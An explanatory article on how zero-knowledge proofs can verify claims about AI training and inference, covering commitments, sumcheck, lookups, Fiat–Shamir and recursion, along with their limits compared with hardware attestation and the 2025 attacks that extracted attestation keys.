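# Zero-knowledge proofs for verifying AI training and inference: what they guarantee and what must still be trusted

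## What has to be verified, and what a zero-knowledge proof is

A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic method for convincing someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In AI, the statement is about a computation, for example that a particular model produced a particular answer or that a training run used a particular dataset. The company that ran the computation makes the proof, and an outsider checks it with software, without seeing the model.

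AI developers constantly make claims of this sort, telling customers which model is answering and governments how much computing a training run took and what data went into it. Outsiders mostly can't check these claims by running everything again with the same data and weights (the billions of numbers that make up a trained model). The weights are valuable property, the data may be private, and repeating a large training run costs about as much as the run itself. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) cites published estimates of $60 million to $120 million for a run on the scale of Llama 3.1 405B, a large model that Meta released in 2024.

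### Who wants to check

The first case is a customer who pays for one model through an API (an interface for sending requests to a model on someone else's servers) and suspects that a cheaper model is answering. *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) explains that a provider saves money by substituting a distilled model, a smaller one trained to imitate the original, or by running the advertised model at lower numerical precision. The customer sees text either way. Overbilling is even harder to catch. Providers charge for tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes, and some bill for reasoning tokens that the customer never sees. A provider can inflate the count of these hidden tokens without changing the answer.

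The fear has some basis, at least for unofficial resellers that claim to pass requests on to well-known models. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested 24 endpoints at three such resellers. Eleven failed a fingerprint check, which compares a model's replies to crafted questions with the genuine model's replies, and three more deviated substantially. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash got 83.82% right through the official API and about 37% through the resellers. The study used the big laboratories' own APIs as the baseline, so it isn't evidence about those laboratories' honesty. Fingerprinting is also probabilistic, and Zhang and colleagues stress that it can support a suspicion of substitution but can't prove it.

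Better testing from the outside seems unlikely to solve the problem of providers substituting one model for another. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found no software method that reliably exposed substitution by a determined provider. The strongest candidate compared the probabilities a model assigns to its tokens, but it works only if the provider discloses them, and even then it was not accurate enough. Eighteen months later, *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) still described audits based only on output as having limited robustness.

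A regulator may instead need to check how much computation a developer used to train a model. *Article 51* of the AI Act, in the European Commission's online edition, presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (the basic additions and multiplications that chips perform) in total. Training Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.8 × 10^25. Exceeding the threshold brings extra duties, and the developer counts the operations. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues describe this as self-reporting with no technical means of checking it.

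Under *Article 92* and the detailed rules in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the Commission can demand source code, model weights and access to the hosting infrastructure when it evaluates a model. Even this access doesn't establish how much compute the training used. Training compute is usually estimated at about six operations per parameter for every token of training text. An inspector can get the number of parameters from the weights, but the weights don't show the number of tokens, so the inspector has to rely on the developer's own logs for it.

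A state that has made an agreement with a rival is in the worst position of all, because it can neither switch providers nor fine anyone. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, start from the familiar arms control problem that states often won't bind themselves unless they can tell whether the other side is bound too. The openness needed to demonstrate compliance may also reveal military or commercial secrets. Harack and colleagues judge that nobody could verify rules on data-centre computation today, but that five years of serious effort would make it possible. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite the Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, as a treaty with no verification regime, and contrast it with the nuclear safeguards system, which includes on-site inspections.

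Diplomacy over AI has barely reached the stage where anyone would need a proof. In late September, Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that Washington and Beijing had agreed to a dialogue that would meet by November ("super intelligence", or SI, is the US administration's name for AI). In mid-November, the two countries' mechanism for warning each other of serious AI incidents was still not operational, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). The two leaders then agreed in Shenzhen that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement contained the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. A cryptographic proof can't verify such an agreement, because it has to prove an exact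 statement.

### Writing the claim down

The provider is the prover, which runs the computation and produces the proof. The verifier is the customer, or a program the customer runs, and it accepts or rejects the proof. In the notation of *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (Peng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), the customer sends an input x, the provider holds a model f with weights θ, and the answer is ŷ = f_θ(x). The statement is the public claim that the model gives ŷ on x. The witness is the private information that makes the statement true, here the weights θ and the intermediate values of the computation.

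In this form, the statement is nearly worthless, because θ can be anything, and some set of weights will turn almost any question into almost any answer. A provider could serve the cheap model and truthfully prove that *some* model gave this reply, so the statement has to specify which model.

A commitment does this. Before serving any customers, the provider publishes a short string c = Hash(θ ‖ r), where a hash function boils data of any length down to a short fingerprint, r is a random string and ‖ means that the two are joined end to end. Balan, Learney and Wood (2025), in *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines*, give the two properties that a commitment needs. It must be hiding, so that c reveals nothing about the weights, and it must be binding, so that the provider can't later open c to different weights. (The random r is there for hiding: without it,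 anyone who guessed θ could hash the guess and compare.) The statement now reads:

*The prover knows θ and r such that c = Hash(θ ‖ r) and f_θ(x) = ŷ.*

The proof must show that the prover knows weights that fit c, because proving only that such weights exist would show very little. A hash function maps endless inputs to a limited number of outputs, so other weights that fit the same c almost certainly exist. Balan and colleagues illustrate this with SHA-256, a standard hash function with 256-bit outputs. There are more 257-bit inputs than outputs, so anyone can prove that two of those inputs share an output without being able to name such a pair. A proof of knowledge is stricter because it requires the prover to have a witness, which here includes the weights. Since nobody can find a second set of weights that fits c, the prover's weights are the ones the provider committed to.

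The same method works for training. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose that a developer publish a single hash before the run begins, fixing the architecture, the dataset and the initial weights. Later statements can then refer to that exact dataset.

A commitment fixes a value but doesn't show that it is the right one. A provider that commits to the cheap model at the start can still produce valid proofs about that model. The customer needs a separate reason to believe that c is a commitment to the advertised model.

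### What a proof guarantees

Three properties define a zero-knowledge proof, and a fourth makes it practical.

Completeness means that an honest prover can get a true statement accepted. If the provider ran the committed model on the customer's question, the check passes. This is not trivial to achieve, because the same model can give slightly different numbers each time it runs on the same question, even when the provider is honest.

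Soundness means that the verifier accepts a false statement only with negligible probability. If the provider answered with the distilled model and the full model would have answered differently, the provider has no realistic chance of producing a proof that passes. If the two answers coincide, the statement is true, but the provider can prove it only by running the full model, which eliminates the saving. Roughly speaking, the mathematics spreads any wrong step so widely that a few random checks will almost surely hit it. Most practical systems offer soundness only against a prover with limited computing power. Cryptographers call these systems "arguments" rather than "proofs", but Balan and colleagues, like most people who write about AI, use "proof" for both.

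Zero knowledge means that the verifier learns that the statement is true and nothing more. A regulator could learn that a run stayed below 10^25 operations without seeing any of the training data. This protects the witness, but anything in the statement is public, so the parties have to be careful about what they include in it. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues accept the criticism that existing proof systems for AI don't keep the model's architecture confidential, which many developers would object to. Their own design moves the architecture into a private specification.

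The fourth property, succinctness, means that the proof is short and that checking it takes far less work than the original computation. A customer with a laptop could check an answer from a model that needs a rack of specialised chips. Peng and colleagues note that making a proof usually takes much more computation than checking one. Succinctness is useful even when nothing needs to be kept secret. Someone who serves an open-weight model has no weights to hide, but customers may still want to know that an answer came from that model.

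Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced zero-knowledge proofs in 1985 as exchanges in which the verifier asks the prover random questions. In 1992 Joe Kilian showed how to make the exchange much shorter than the computation being proved. Cryptographers later removed the back-and-forth, so that one proof can convince any number of verifiers, and developed the families of proofs called SNARKs and STARKs. Most work on zero-knowledge proofs for AI now builds on these families.

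### A correct computation is not a safe model

A zero-knowledge proof can establish, to an extremely high standard, that a computation happened as described, but it doesn't show whether the model is dangerous. If a model writes out a recipe for a nerve agent, a valid proof can still show that the committed weights produced it.

The AI Act also separates these two things. Its compute threshold only creates a presumption. A provider above the threshold may argue that its model poses no systemic risk, and the Commission may designate a model below it. Evaluating the model, testing it adversarially and reducing its risks are duties separate from counting compute. Even a flawless proof that a run took 9 × 10^24 operations would establish only that the model falls below the threshold, not what the model can do.

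A proof can cover a safety claim only to the extent that someone has turned the claim into a computation. Peng and colleagues describe verifiable testing, in which a developer proves that a committed model earned its reported score on a declared set of test questions. If the test is a list of 500 dangerous requests, for example, the developer could prove that the model refused 490 of them. This would be valuable because the developer could no longer invent the score, and a customer could check that later answers come from the tested model. But cryptography can't show whether those were the right 500 requests, or whether the model would refuse the same requests in different words.

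### Five places where trust can fail

Even the narrower guarantee, that a computation happened as stated, depends on each of five things: the statement, the computation, the proof, the physical machines and the verifier. The statement might be a developer's claim that a training run stayed under 10^25 operations.

Somebody has to turn that claim into an exact statement, which can be true and still mislead, for instance if the developer did half of the training in a second run that it never declared. The computation then has to be translated into a form that a proof system can handle. This may be a circuit, which is a large set of algebraic constraints, or an ordinary program for a zkVM, a system that proves what a simulated processor did. If the translator forgets a constraint, the prover can satisfy all the others and prove something false. The proof also depends on sound mathematics and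 on cryptographic assumptions, such as that nobody can find two inputs with the same hash.

A proof on its own covers only numbers supplied by the developer, so what the physical machines did has to be verified separately. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues point out that a developer who produces all the commitments could fabricate a consistent set for a run that never took place. They propose a physical witness, a device outside the developer's control that records traffic between the machines while they work. Other designs rely on attestation, in which the chip signs a report about the code it is running.

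The verifier is also software running on somebody's computer. A bug in that software, or an intruder on that computer, can turn a rejection into an acceptance, and the regulator reading the result would have no way to tell.

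## How the mathematics catches a false computation

Checking a proof can take much less work than repeating the computation because the prover can't predict the random checks. Proof systems for AI use such checks repeatedly. The prover turns the model into equations, commits to the numbers that appear in them, and then answers questions about them at randomly chosen points. If any equation is false, the answers will almost certainly be inconsistent.

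### Turning a layer into equations

Most of the computation in a neural network is matrix multiplication. A typical layer multiplies a table of numbers X, with one row for each token, by a table of weights W. It then applies a non-linear function to every entry of the result, often ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The numbers that pass from one layer to the next are called activations. *Range-Arithmetic* (2025) points out that convolutions and batch normalisation, two operations common in image models, also reduce to matrix multiplication. An efficient way to check matrix products therefore covers most of a model.

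Proof systems do their arithmetic in a finite field. In the simplest case, this means the whole numbers from 0 to p − 1, where p is a prime and every result wraps around at p. With p = 97, 60 + 50 is 13 and −1 is 96. Division works too. One half is 49, because 2 × 49 = 98, which wraps around to 1. There is no rounding, so an equation either holds exactly or fails. The random checks depend on a fact from school algebra that also holds in finite fields: a nonzero polynomial of degree d has at most d roots.

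Real weights are fractions, so the prover first multiplies them by a fixed scale and rounds them to whole numbers. The proof is therefore about a rounded copy of the model. The field must be very large. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a system for proving how a committed language model scores on text an auditor picks, uses one with about 2^255 elements.

Each entry of Y = XW gives one equation, or constraint:

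y_ij − (x_i1·w_1j + x_i2·w_2j + …) = 0

Together the constraints form the circuit. In Peng and colleagues' general form, a circuit C takes the public input x and the witness w, and the prover claims to know a w that makes every output of C(x, w) zero. A language model requires a huge number of these equations, and the verifier isn't allowed to see most of the numbers in them.

### Freivalds' check

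In 1977 Rūsiņš Freivalds published a way to check a matrix product without redoing the multiplication. In an example using arithmetic modulo 97, A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but a dishonest prover claims it is a matrix C with rows (19, 22) and (43, 51).

The verifier picks a random vector r, say (3, 5), and computes A(Br) and Cr. If C really is AB, the two must agree.

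- Br = (5·3 + 6·5, 7·3 + 8·5) = (45, 61)
- A(Br) = (45 + 122, 135 + 244) = (167, 379), which is (70, 88) modulo 97
- Cr = (57 + 110, 129 + 255) = (167, 384), which is (70, 93) modulo 97

The two values don't match, since 93 is 5 more than 88. The falsified entry is too large by 1, and the check multiplies that error by the second entry of r. The check therefore misses the error only when the second entry is 0, which is one of its 97 possible values.

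The same bound holds for any false C. If C is wrong anywhere, some row of C − AB has a non-zero entry. Whatever the other entries of r are, exactly one value of the matching entry of r makes that row's product with r zero, so the check misses the error with probability at most 1/p. In a field of 2^255 elements, this is about one chance in 6 × 10^76. The verifier could instead keep p = 97 and repeat the check, but ten repetitions only reduce the chance to about one in 7 × 10^19.

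Multiplying two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices in the ordinary way takes 4,096³ multiplications, or about 6.9 × 10¹⁰. Freivalds' check multiplies a matrix by a vector three times, which takes 3 × 4,096², or about 5 × 10⁷, roughly 1,400 times fewer multiplications.

A prover who knows r beforehand can defeat the check. If they expect r to be (3, 5), they can add 5 to the first entry of a row and subtract 3 from the second, and the check won't detect the change because 5·3 − 3·5 = 0. For example, the false product with rows (19, 22) and (48, 47) passes. The prover must therefore commit to the weights and activations before the verifier picks the random values, which cryptographers call challenges.

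### Sumcheck

Freivalds' check still requires the verifier to read all three matrices, which is slow, and impossible when one of them holds secret weights. The sumcheck protocol, which Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan published in 1992, removes this requirement.

It starts by turning each table into a polynomial. For a table T with two rows and two columns, numbered 0 and 1, the polynomial is

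T(u, v) = (1−u)(1−v)·T₀₀ + (1−u)v·T₀₁ + u(1−v)·T₁₀ + uv·T₁₁

When u and v are 0 or 1, the formula returns an entry of the table. It also has values at other points, and at a point like (3, 5) every entry contributes to the value. Cryptographers call this polynomial the multilinear extension of the table. At (3, 5), the extension of the true product from the example above is 69, and that of the falsified one is 84. Larger tables work the same way, with one variable for each binary digit of the row and column numbers. If two tables with 2^n entries differ, their extensions agree at a random point with probability at most n/p. The verifier can therefore work with single values instead of tables.

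The extensions of A, B and their product C satisfy

C(u, v) = Σ_b A(u, b)·B(b, v)

where b runs over the numbers of the columns of A. At (3, 5) the sum is 7·10 + 8·12 = 166, which is 69 modulo 97. A prover who has committed to the falsified C has to defend 84.

The verifier asks for a polynomial g(X), which should be A(3, X)·B(X, 5) = (7 + X)(10 + 2X) = 70 + 24X + 2X², and checks that g(0) + g(1) equals the claimed total modulo 97. The correct polynomial gives 69, so the dishonest prover must send a different one, such as 70 + 39X + 2X², which gives the claimed 84. The verifier then picks a random point, say X = 4, where the false polynomial equals 64. The verifier computes A(3, 4)·B(4, 5) = 11·18 = 198, which is 4 modulo 97, and rejects the proof because the values differ. Two different polynomials of degree 2 agree at no more than two points, so a false polynomial passes this round with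 probability at most 2/97.

With bigger matrices there are more rounds. The column numbers of a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix have 12 binary digits, so the protocol takes 12 rounds. In each one the prover sends a polynomial in a single variable, the verifier checks that its values at 0 and 1 add up to the current claim, and its value at a fresh random point becomes the next claim. A false claim stays false unless the random point happens to be one where the false and true polynomials meet. If the polynomials have degree at most μ and there are n rounds, a false sum survives with probability at most

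μn / p

For the 4,096 by 4,096 product, this is 24/2^255, or less than 2^−250. The prover has sent 36 numbers over the rounds. *The Sum-check Protocol*, documentation from a16z crypto, the crypto arm of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, describes the result as reducing 2^v evaluations of a polynomial to one.

Doubling the size of a table adds only one round, so very large models barely weaken the guarantee. Liang and colleagues' longest sumcheck covers 2^23 entries with polynomials of degree 4, and its error is still below 2^−248. Proving a matrix product also takes far fewer multiplications than computing it, although multiplying 255-bit numbers is much slower than the arithmetic that AI chips normally do. After computing the product, the prover first collapses each matrix to a single vector at the random point, which takes about 3.4 × 10^7 multiplications for two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices.

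### Commitments that open at one point

At the end of the example, the verifier needed A(3, 4) and B(4, 5), which somebody has to supply. In *SafetyNets* (2017), an early application of sumcheck to neural networks, the verifier itself computed such values from the weights. This requires the verifier to have the weights and takes time proportional to the number of them.

A polynomial commitment avoids both problems. To open an ordinary hash commitment, the prover must reveal everything that went into it. With a polynomial commitment, the prover fixes the entire table in advance and later proves the value of its extension at one point, without revealing the table. Sumcheck reduces a claim about millions of numbers to a claim about one such value, which the verifier can check against the commitment.

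One widely used scheme, KZG, relies on polynomial division. If f(x) = y, then X − x divides f(X) − y without a remainder. For example, if f(X) = 5 + 2X, then f(4) = 13, and dividing f(X) − 13 = 2X − 8 by X − 4 gives exactly 2. If the prover claims instead that f(4) = 14, the division leaves a remainder, so no polynomial can serve as the quotient. The prover sends a commitment to the quotient, and the verifier checks the division with one equation on points of an elliptic curve, a mathematical structure where some calculations are easy to do but, as far as anyone knows, infeasible to reverse.

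KZG requires a number τ that nobody knows. *ZKTorch* (Chen, Tang and Kang, 2025), which presents a system that compiles many kinds of AI models into proofs, describes the usual solution, a ceremony in which several parties jointly generate public values that depend on τ. Nobody can recover τ as long as one of the parties is honest, but if they all colluded, they could recover it and prove false values.

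Liang and colleagues use a commitment that doesn't need this ceremony. They arrange the table as a grid and turn each row into one point on an elliptic curve. They add a random term to every row, which does the same job as the random string r in a hash commitment. They also mask the polynomials that the prover sends during sumcheck, which would otherwise leak information about the weights.

A large quantum computer would break both of these schemes. Commitments built from hash functions, such as FRI and WHIR, should remain secure. *Frontiers and Open Problems*, a chapter of an online textbook, explains that the best known quantum attack on hash functions gives only a quadratic speed-up, which a longer hash cancels out. Resistance to quantum attacks could matter for a treaty whose proofs must stay convincing for decades.

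According to *Sum-check Is All You Need* (Thaler, 2025), the prover's work consists mostly of committing to data and proving that the committed data is well formed. Thaler, who calls the survey opinionated, argues that the fastest systems use sumcheck to reduce the work of both.

### Looking up the non-linear functions

Sumcheck works well on matrix products because they involve only addition and multiplication. But no low-degree polynomial over a finite field matches ReLU or the exponential function. *SafetyNets* avoided this problem by using networks whose non-linear function was squaring. Newer systems let the prover look up these functions' values in a public table.

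Suppose that the inputs to ReLU can only be −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2. The table then has five rows, each with an input and its output: (−2, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2). If a layer's inputs are 2, −1 and 2 and the prover claims the outputs 2, 0 and 2, the prover has to show that every pair occurs somewhere in the table. The verifier first sends a random number, say 10, which merges each pair into one number, the input plus 10 times the output. The layer's pairs become 22, −1 and 22, and the table becomes −2, −1, 0, 11 and 22. The prover also commits to how often the layer uses each row. Then the verifier picks another random number β, and the prover shows that

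1/(β+22) + 1/(β−1) + 1/(β+22) = 2/(β+22) + 1/(β−1)

The left side has one term per lookup, and the right side has one per table row, multiplied by its count (rows with a count of zero drop out). If the prover claims that ReLU turns −1 into 1, the left side contains the term 1/(β+9). The right side has no such term, so the two sides can be equal at only a few values of β. Both sides are sums, so sumcheck can verify them too.

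The verifier has to build the table itself, because otherwise the prover could supply a table for some other function and correctly prove that the layer followed it. Liang and colleagues put the chance that a false pair passes their largest lookup, which checks 2^23 pairs against a table of 2^12 rows, below 2^−220.

A table with a row for every possible input soon becomes too long, particularly for softmax, which uses exponentials to turn a language model's attention scores into proportions. An input of 24 binary digits would need nearly 17 million rows. Liang and colleagues split the input into groups of digits and use the fact that e^(a+b) = e^a·e^b. Three groups of eight digits need three tables of 256 rows each, and the prover multiplies the three results.

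Even so, softmax accounts for 56–64% of their estimated proving time on models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters. The proofs for the layers that multiply by weights take only 4.1 to 6 seconds out of 41 to 59, even though matrix multiplication dominates the running of the model itself. These figures are estimates because they timed the operations separately, on synthetic numbers, and added up the results.

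Lookups also check rounding. Multiplying two scaled numbers multiplies their scales too, so the prover has to divide the result to restore the original scale. A lookup can show that the remainder lies in the allowed range, so the prover can't round to a more convenient number.

### Joining the layers

Proving that each layer was computed correctly doesn't prove that the whole model was, because the prover might have run a layer on something other than the previous layer's output. Liang and colleagues link the layers by working backwards from the model's output. They start with a claim that the extension of the last layer's output has a certain value at a certain point. Sumcheck reduces this to one claim about the layer's weights and another about its input. The verifier later checks the weight claim against the commitment. The layer's input should be the previous layer's output, so the input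 claim becomes the starting claim for the previous layer, and the verifier checks that the point and value are the same in both layers' proofs.

Unless a random check misses the error, which is very unlikely, a false answer leaves the prover with a false claim about either a layer's weights or the layer below. This repeats down the layers until the false claim is about the committed weights or the original text. The prover can't open the commitment to a false value, and the verifier has the text and can check it directly.

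Chen and colleagues instead join the layers with commitments. They break a model into small operations and commit to the numbers that pass between them, so the commitment to one operation's output is also the commitment to the next one's input.

Each piece of a proof adds a chance that a false claim will pass, but the total chance is at most the sum of the individual chances. Liang and colleagues count 1,166 to 1,926 separate arguments for each of the four models of 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and the errors from all their random checks total less than 2^−209. The weakest part is the cryptography behind the commitments. They estimate its error at about 2^−128 for each of two assumptions, which brings the error of the complete proof to around 2^−127. Chen and colleagues' system can produce up to 100,000 pieces, and they also find the total error negligible.

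### Getting rid of the conversation

So far, the verifier has had to send challenges during the proof, which is awkward for a provider with millions of customers. Nobody else can rely on the transcript either, because a prover and verifier who agreed on the challenges beforehand could have faked it.

The Fiat–Shamir transformation replaces the verifier's random numbers with the output of a hash function. The prover commits to the tables, hashes the commitments together with the statement, and uses the result as the first challenge. The prover hashes again after each further message to get the next challenge. Anyone can recompute the hashes to confirm that the prover used the right challenges. If the prover changes a committed table to suit a challenge, the hash changes, and so does the challenge.

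Unlike in a live exchange, a dishonest prover can now retry in private. With p = 97, the prover could adjust the false matrix, hash it, check whether the resulting challenge misses the error, and expect to succeed after about a hundred attempts, which a laptop can make almost instantly. When each attempt succeeds with probability 2^−127, no computer could make enough attempts to expect success.

The hash must cover everything the prover could otherwise adjust afterwards, including the statement being proved. Attackers have exploited systems that left something out.

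### Proofs about proofs

Checking a proof is itself a computation, so a prover can translate the check into a circuit and prove that it succeeded. This technique, called recursion, makes it feasible to divide a huge computation among many machines and still end up with one short proof. The final verifier checks only that proof, which shows that the other proofs exist and that they passed.

*Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) applies this to a single matrix product. It cuts the two matrices into short segments, makes a proof for each, pairs the proofs of matching segments, and merges them two at a time in a tree until one proof remains.

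Folding, a technique related to recursion that takes less computation, postpones the checks and combines them. Suppose two proofs are valid exactly when the numbers e₁ and e₂ are both zero. Instead of checking each number, a verifier can pick a random γ and check once that e₁ + γ·e₂ is zero. If either number isn't zero, at most one value of γ makes the sum zero, just as in Freivalds' check. Chen and colleagues use a more elaborate version to fold many proofs into one. They fold pairs in parallel rather than one after another, which made proving up to six times faster.

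Recursion compresses the evidence but doesn't correct mistakes in it. If the circuit that checks the inner proof leaves out a step, the outer proof can be valid even when the inner proof is invalid, and the final verifier never receives the inner proof.

### zkVMs

Writing a circuit by hand is slow and easy to get wrong. Nair, Thaler and Zhu (2025) describe a zkVM as instead letting the prover show that it correctly ran a specified program, called the guest program, on a witness. The guest program is machine code for an instruction set such as RISC-V, an open design for processors. A programmer can write it in a normal language and compile it. The constraints describe the simulated processor rather than the particular program.

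The constraints must establish that the processor executed every instruction correctly and that every value it read from memory was the last one written there. To check both, Jolt, a zkVM from a16z crypto, converts every action of the machine into either a lookup in a read-only table or a read or write of registers and memory, according to the firm's *Introducing Twist and Shout*. Jolt then uses sumcheck for most of the rest of the proof.

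This generality requires a lot of computation, and Nair and colleagues say that existing zkVMs still take a long time to run and use a lot of memory. A billion steps is already a long execution for a zkVM to prove, and multiplying two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices in the ordinary way takes about 69 billion multiplications, each at least one instruction. A zkVM is therefore a poor choice for running a large model instruction by instruction, but it works much better for the smaller programs around the model, such as one that adds up the operations in a log or checks other proofs.

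### What soundness rests on

The 2^−127 chance of accepting a false computation holds only if the commitments are binding, the prover can't predict the challenges, and the circuit is correct.

If the commitments aren't binding, a prover can wait for the random point and then open the table to whatever value satisfies the equations. Binding depends on a mathematical problem that nobody has solved efficiently, such as inverting operations on elliptic curves. KZG also requires that at least one participant in the ceremony was honest.

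Predictable challenges are just as damaging, as the false product with the rows (19, 22) and (48, 47) showed. In a live exchange, the verifier needs a good source of randomness. Security proofs for Fiat–Shamir usually treat the hash as a truly random function. No real hash function is truly random, although cryptographers have long used good ones this way.

Whether the circuit is correct is harder to establish, because no number measures how likely that is. Chen and colleagues name the security of the cryptography and the correctness of the translated computation as the two critical properties of a proof system. If a programmer forgets the lookup that ties ReLU's output to its input, for example, the prover can choose any output and the verifier will still accept the proof. Missing constraints of this kind have led verifiers to accept false proofs in practice.

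The verifier usually checks a proof without looking at the circuit. In the scheme Peng and colleagues describe, a preliminary step turns the circuit into a proving key for the prover and a short verification key for the verifier. A verifier who uses the wrong verification key may be checking a different computation.

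## What the prover's hardware can and cannot spoil

Soundness depends on the commitments, the challenges and the circuit, but not on the machine that produces the proof, so a verifier can accept a proof from a computer it has no reason to trust. This is useful in AI because the developer often controls the computer, and under a treaty the developer may answer to a rival government.

### Why a bad chip can't prove a falsehood

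Suppose a hardware fault flips one bit while the prover multiplies the two small matrices from the Freivalds example. Flipping the last bit of the correct entry, 50 (110010 in binary), gives 51 (110011), the same wrong entry that the dishonest prover claimed. The check catches the error just as reliably as before, because the verifier only tests whether the numbers satisfy an equation, regardless of whether a fault or fraud produced them.

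Soundness holds against every prover that can't break the cryptography, including one whose chip has a back door or secretly swaps in other weights. A chip can affect the verifier only through the numbers it sends. Except with negligible probability, those numbers either form a valid proof of a true statement or fail the check.

If a fault damages the weights before the provider commits to them, the provider can still produce valid proofs, but those proofs will be about the damaged weights rather than the intended ones. For an open-weight model, an auditor could catch this by checking the commitment against the published files.

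The verifier must still trust its own computer and, if the proof system uses KZG, the computer of at least one participant in the setup ceremony.

### What a bad chip can still do

A compromised chip can leak the witness, which includes the model's weights and activations, no matter how good the proof is. Zero knowledge limits what the verifier learns from the proof, but the prover's machine holds this data unencrypted and can send it over the network. A developer that rents outside machines to speed up proving also gives their owner a chance to leak the data.

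The proof itself can also leak secrets. A commitment c = Hash(θ ‖ r) needs a random r, but a sabotaged chip could try different values of r until the last eight bits of c match eight bits of a secret. This takes 256 attempts on average, and the result looks like any other commitment. Thirty-two such commitments would reveal a 256-bit encryption key, enough to decrypt a stolen copy of the weights, and the verifier would accept every proof. The developer therefore needs a trustworthy source of randomness, even though the verifier's check doesn't depend on where r came from.

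A chip can also fail to produce a proof. This lets no false statement through, but a regulator has to decide how to treat a missing proof. If the rules excuse hardware failures, a developer that broke a compute limit will claim one, but if they don't, whoever planted a back door in the chips can put an honest developer in breach by blocking its proof. A sensible rule would give the developer a deadline and let it try again on other machines, since a proof is equally convincing whichever machine produces it. The developer can retry only if it has kept the witness.

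Finally, the owner of the hardware chooses which computations to prove. A provider could run the advertised model for customers who ask for proofs and a cheaper one for everyone else. A proof doesn't show which chips did the work or what else they ran, so detecting undeclared work takes outside evidence, such as traffic recorded by a tap on the network between the machines.

### Four ways to check a computation

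Zero-knowledge proofs compete with three other methods, all of which are cheaper in at least some settings.

| Method | What the verifier must trust | What the check reveals | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation by a trusted execution environment | The chip's design, its maker's keys and whoever has physical access to the machine | A hash of the software, if the hardware holds | A few per cent of speed |
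| Re-execution by a second party | At least one honest party that repeats the work, and arithmetic that gives everyone the same result | The weights and data, to everyone who repeats the work | Another full run for each party, or a sample of answers |
| Statistical fingerprints | A reference copy of the model and a well-chosen threshold | The weights, to whoever runs the reference copy | One pass through the model for each answer checked |
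| Zero-knowledge proof | The cryptography, the circuit and the verifier's own software and machine | Only the statement, if the prover's machine doesn't leak | Far more computation than the original for the prover, little for the verifier |

### Attestation

A trusted execution environment, or TEE, is a protected area of a processor that isolates a program from the rest of the machine, including the operating system, and encrypts its memory. Intel sells SGX, which protects single programs, and TDX, which protects whole virtual machines (computers simulated in software). AMD's SEV-SNP also protects virtual machines. Cloud companies use TEEs to assure customers that even the cloud's own staff can't read their data.

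The evidence is a chain of signatures. The manufacturer gives each chip a private key and signs a certificate confirming that the key belongs to a genuine chip. When the protected software starts, the chip hashes it and signs the hash, called a measurement. The verifier checks both signatures, then compares the measurement with the expected value for the approved software.

On NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, the manufacturer fuses the key into the silicon, according to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down*. An online service checks the GPU's report together with one from the server's Intel or AMD processor. If both match the reference values, the model's owner can send the key that decrypts the weights. Because this usually happens only once, at startup, it doesn't delay individual answers, but the verifier must trust the approved software to behave properly from then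 on.

Attestation's main advantage is that it already works on very large models. NVIDIA tested Qwen 3.5, an open-weight model with 397 billion parameters, and found that protection reduced throughput by 1.0% to 7.5%, depending on the length of the text and the number of simultaneous requests. This is the vendor's own test of one model on one type of server, but even if the true reduction were several times larger, attestation would still add far less overhead than a zero-knowledge proof.

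Attestation is reliable only if the chip's signing key stays secret. The verifier trusts any report signed with that key, so anyone who extracts the key can sign a report about software that never ran. A zero-knowledge proof doesn't depend on a key in the hardware, because the verifier checks that the numbers satisfy equations that nobody can cheat.

### The attacks of 2025

In September and October 2025, researchers published three attacks that hobbyists could use to obtain attestation keys. All three use an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between the processor and a memory module.

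The WireTap attack, from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, recovered Intel SGX's attestation key with second-hand equipment costing less than $1,000, according to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*. Battering RAM needed limited access to the server's motherboard and a module costing less than 50 euros, according to KU Leuven, whose researchers helped develop the attack. WireTap only monitored memory traffic, while Battering RAM redirected it to gain access to protected memory. Both attacks worked on DDR4, an older generation of memory.

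The third attack, *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026), extended the problem to DDR5, the memory in current servers. The setup again cost less than $1,000, whereas earlier work had estimated about $170,000. The attack exploited the processors' deterministic memory encryption, in which the same data in the same place always produces the same encrypted text. An observer who can't read the text can still recognise repetitions, and repetitions during a signing operation revealed the key.

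The researchers extracted the keys from fully updated Intel machines and could use them to sign SGX or TDX reports for software running without any protection. One forged report contained nonsensical measurements and still passed at Intel's highest trust level, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post by an employee of Ritual, a blockchain company that uses TEEs. On AMD's newest processors, Chuang and colleagues extracted signing keys from a program inside a protected virtual machine, which breached secrecy but did not forge an attestation.

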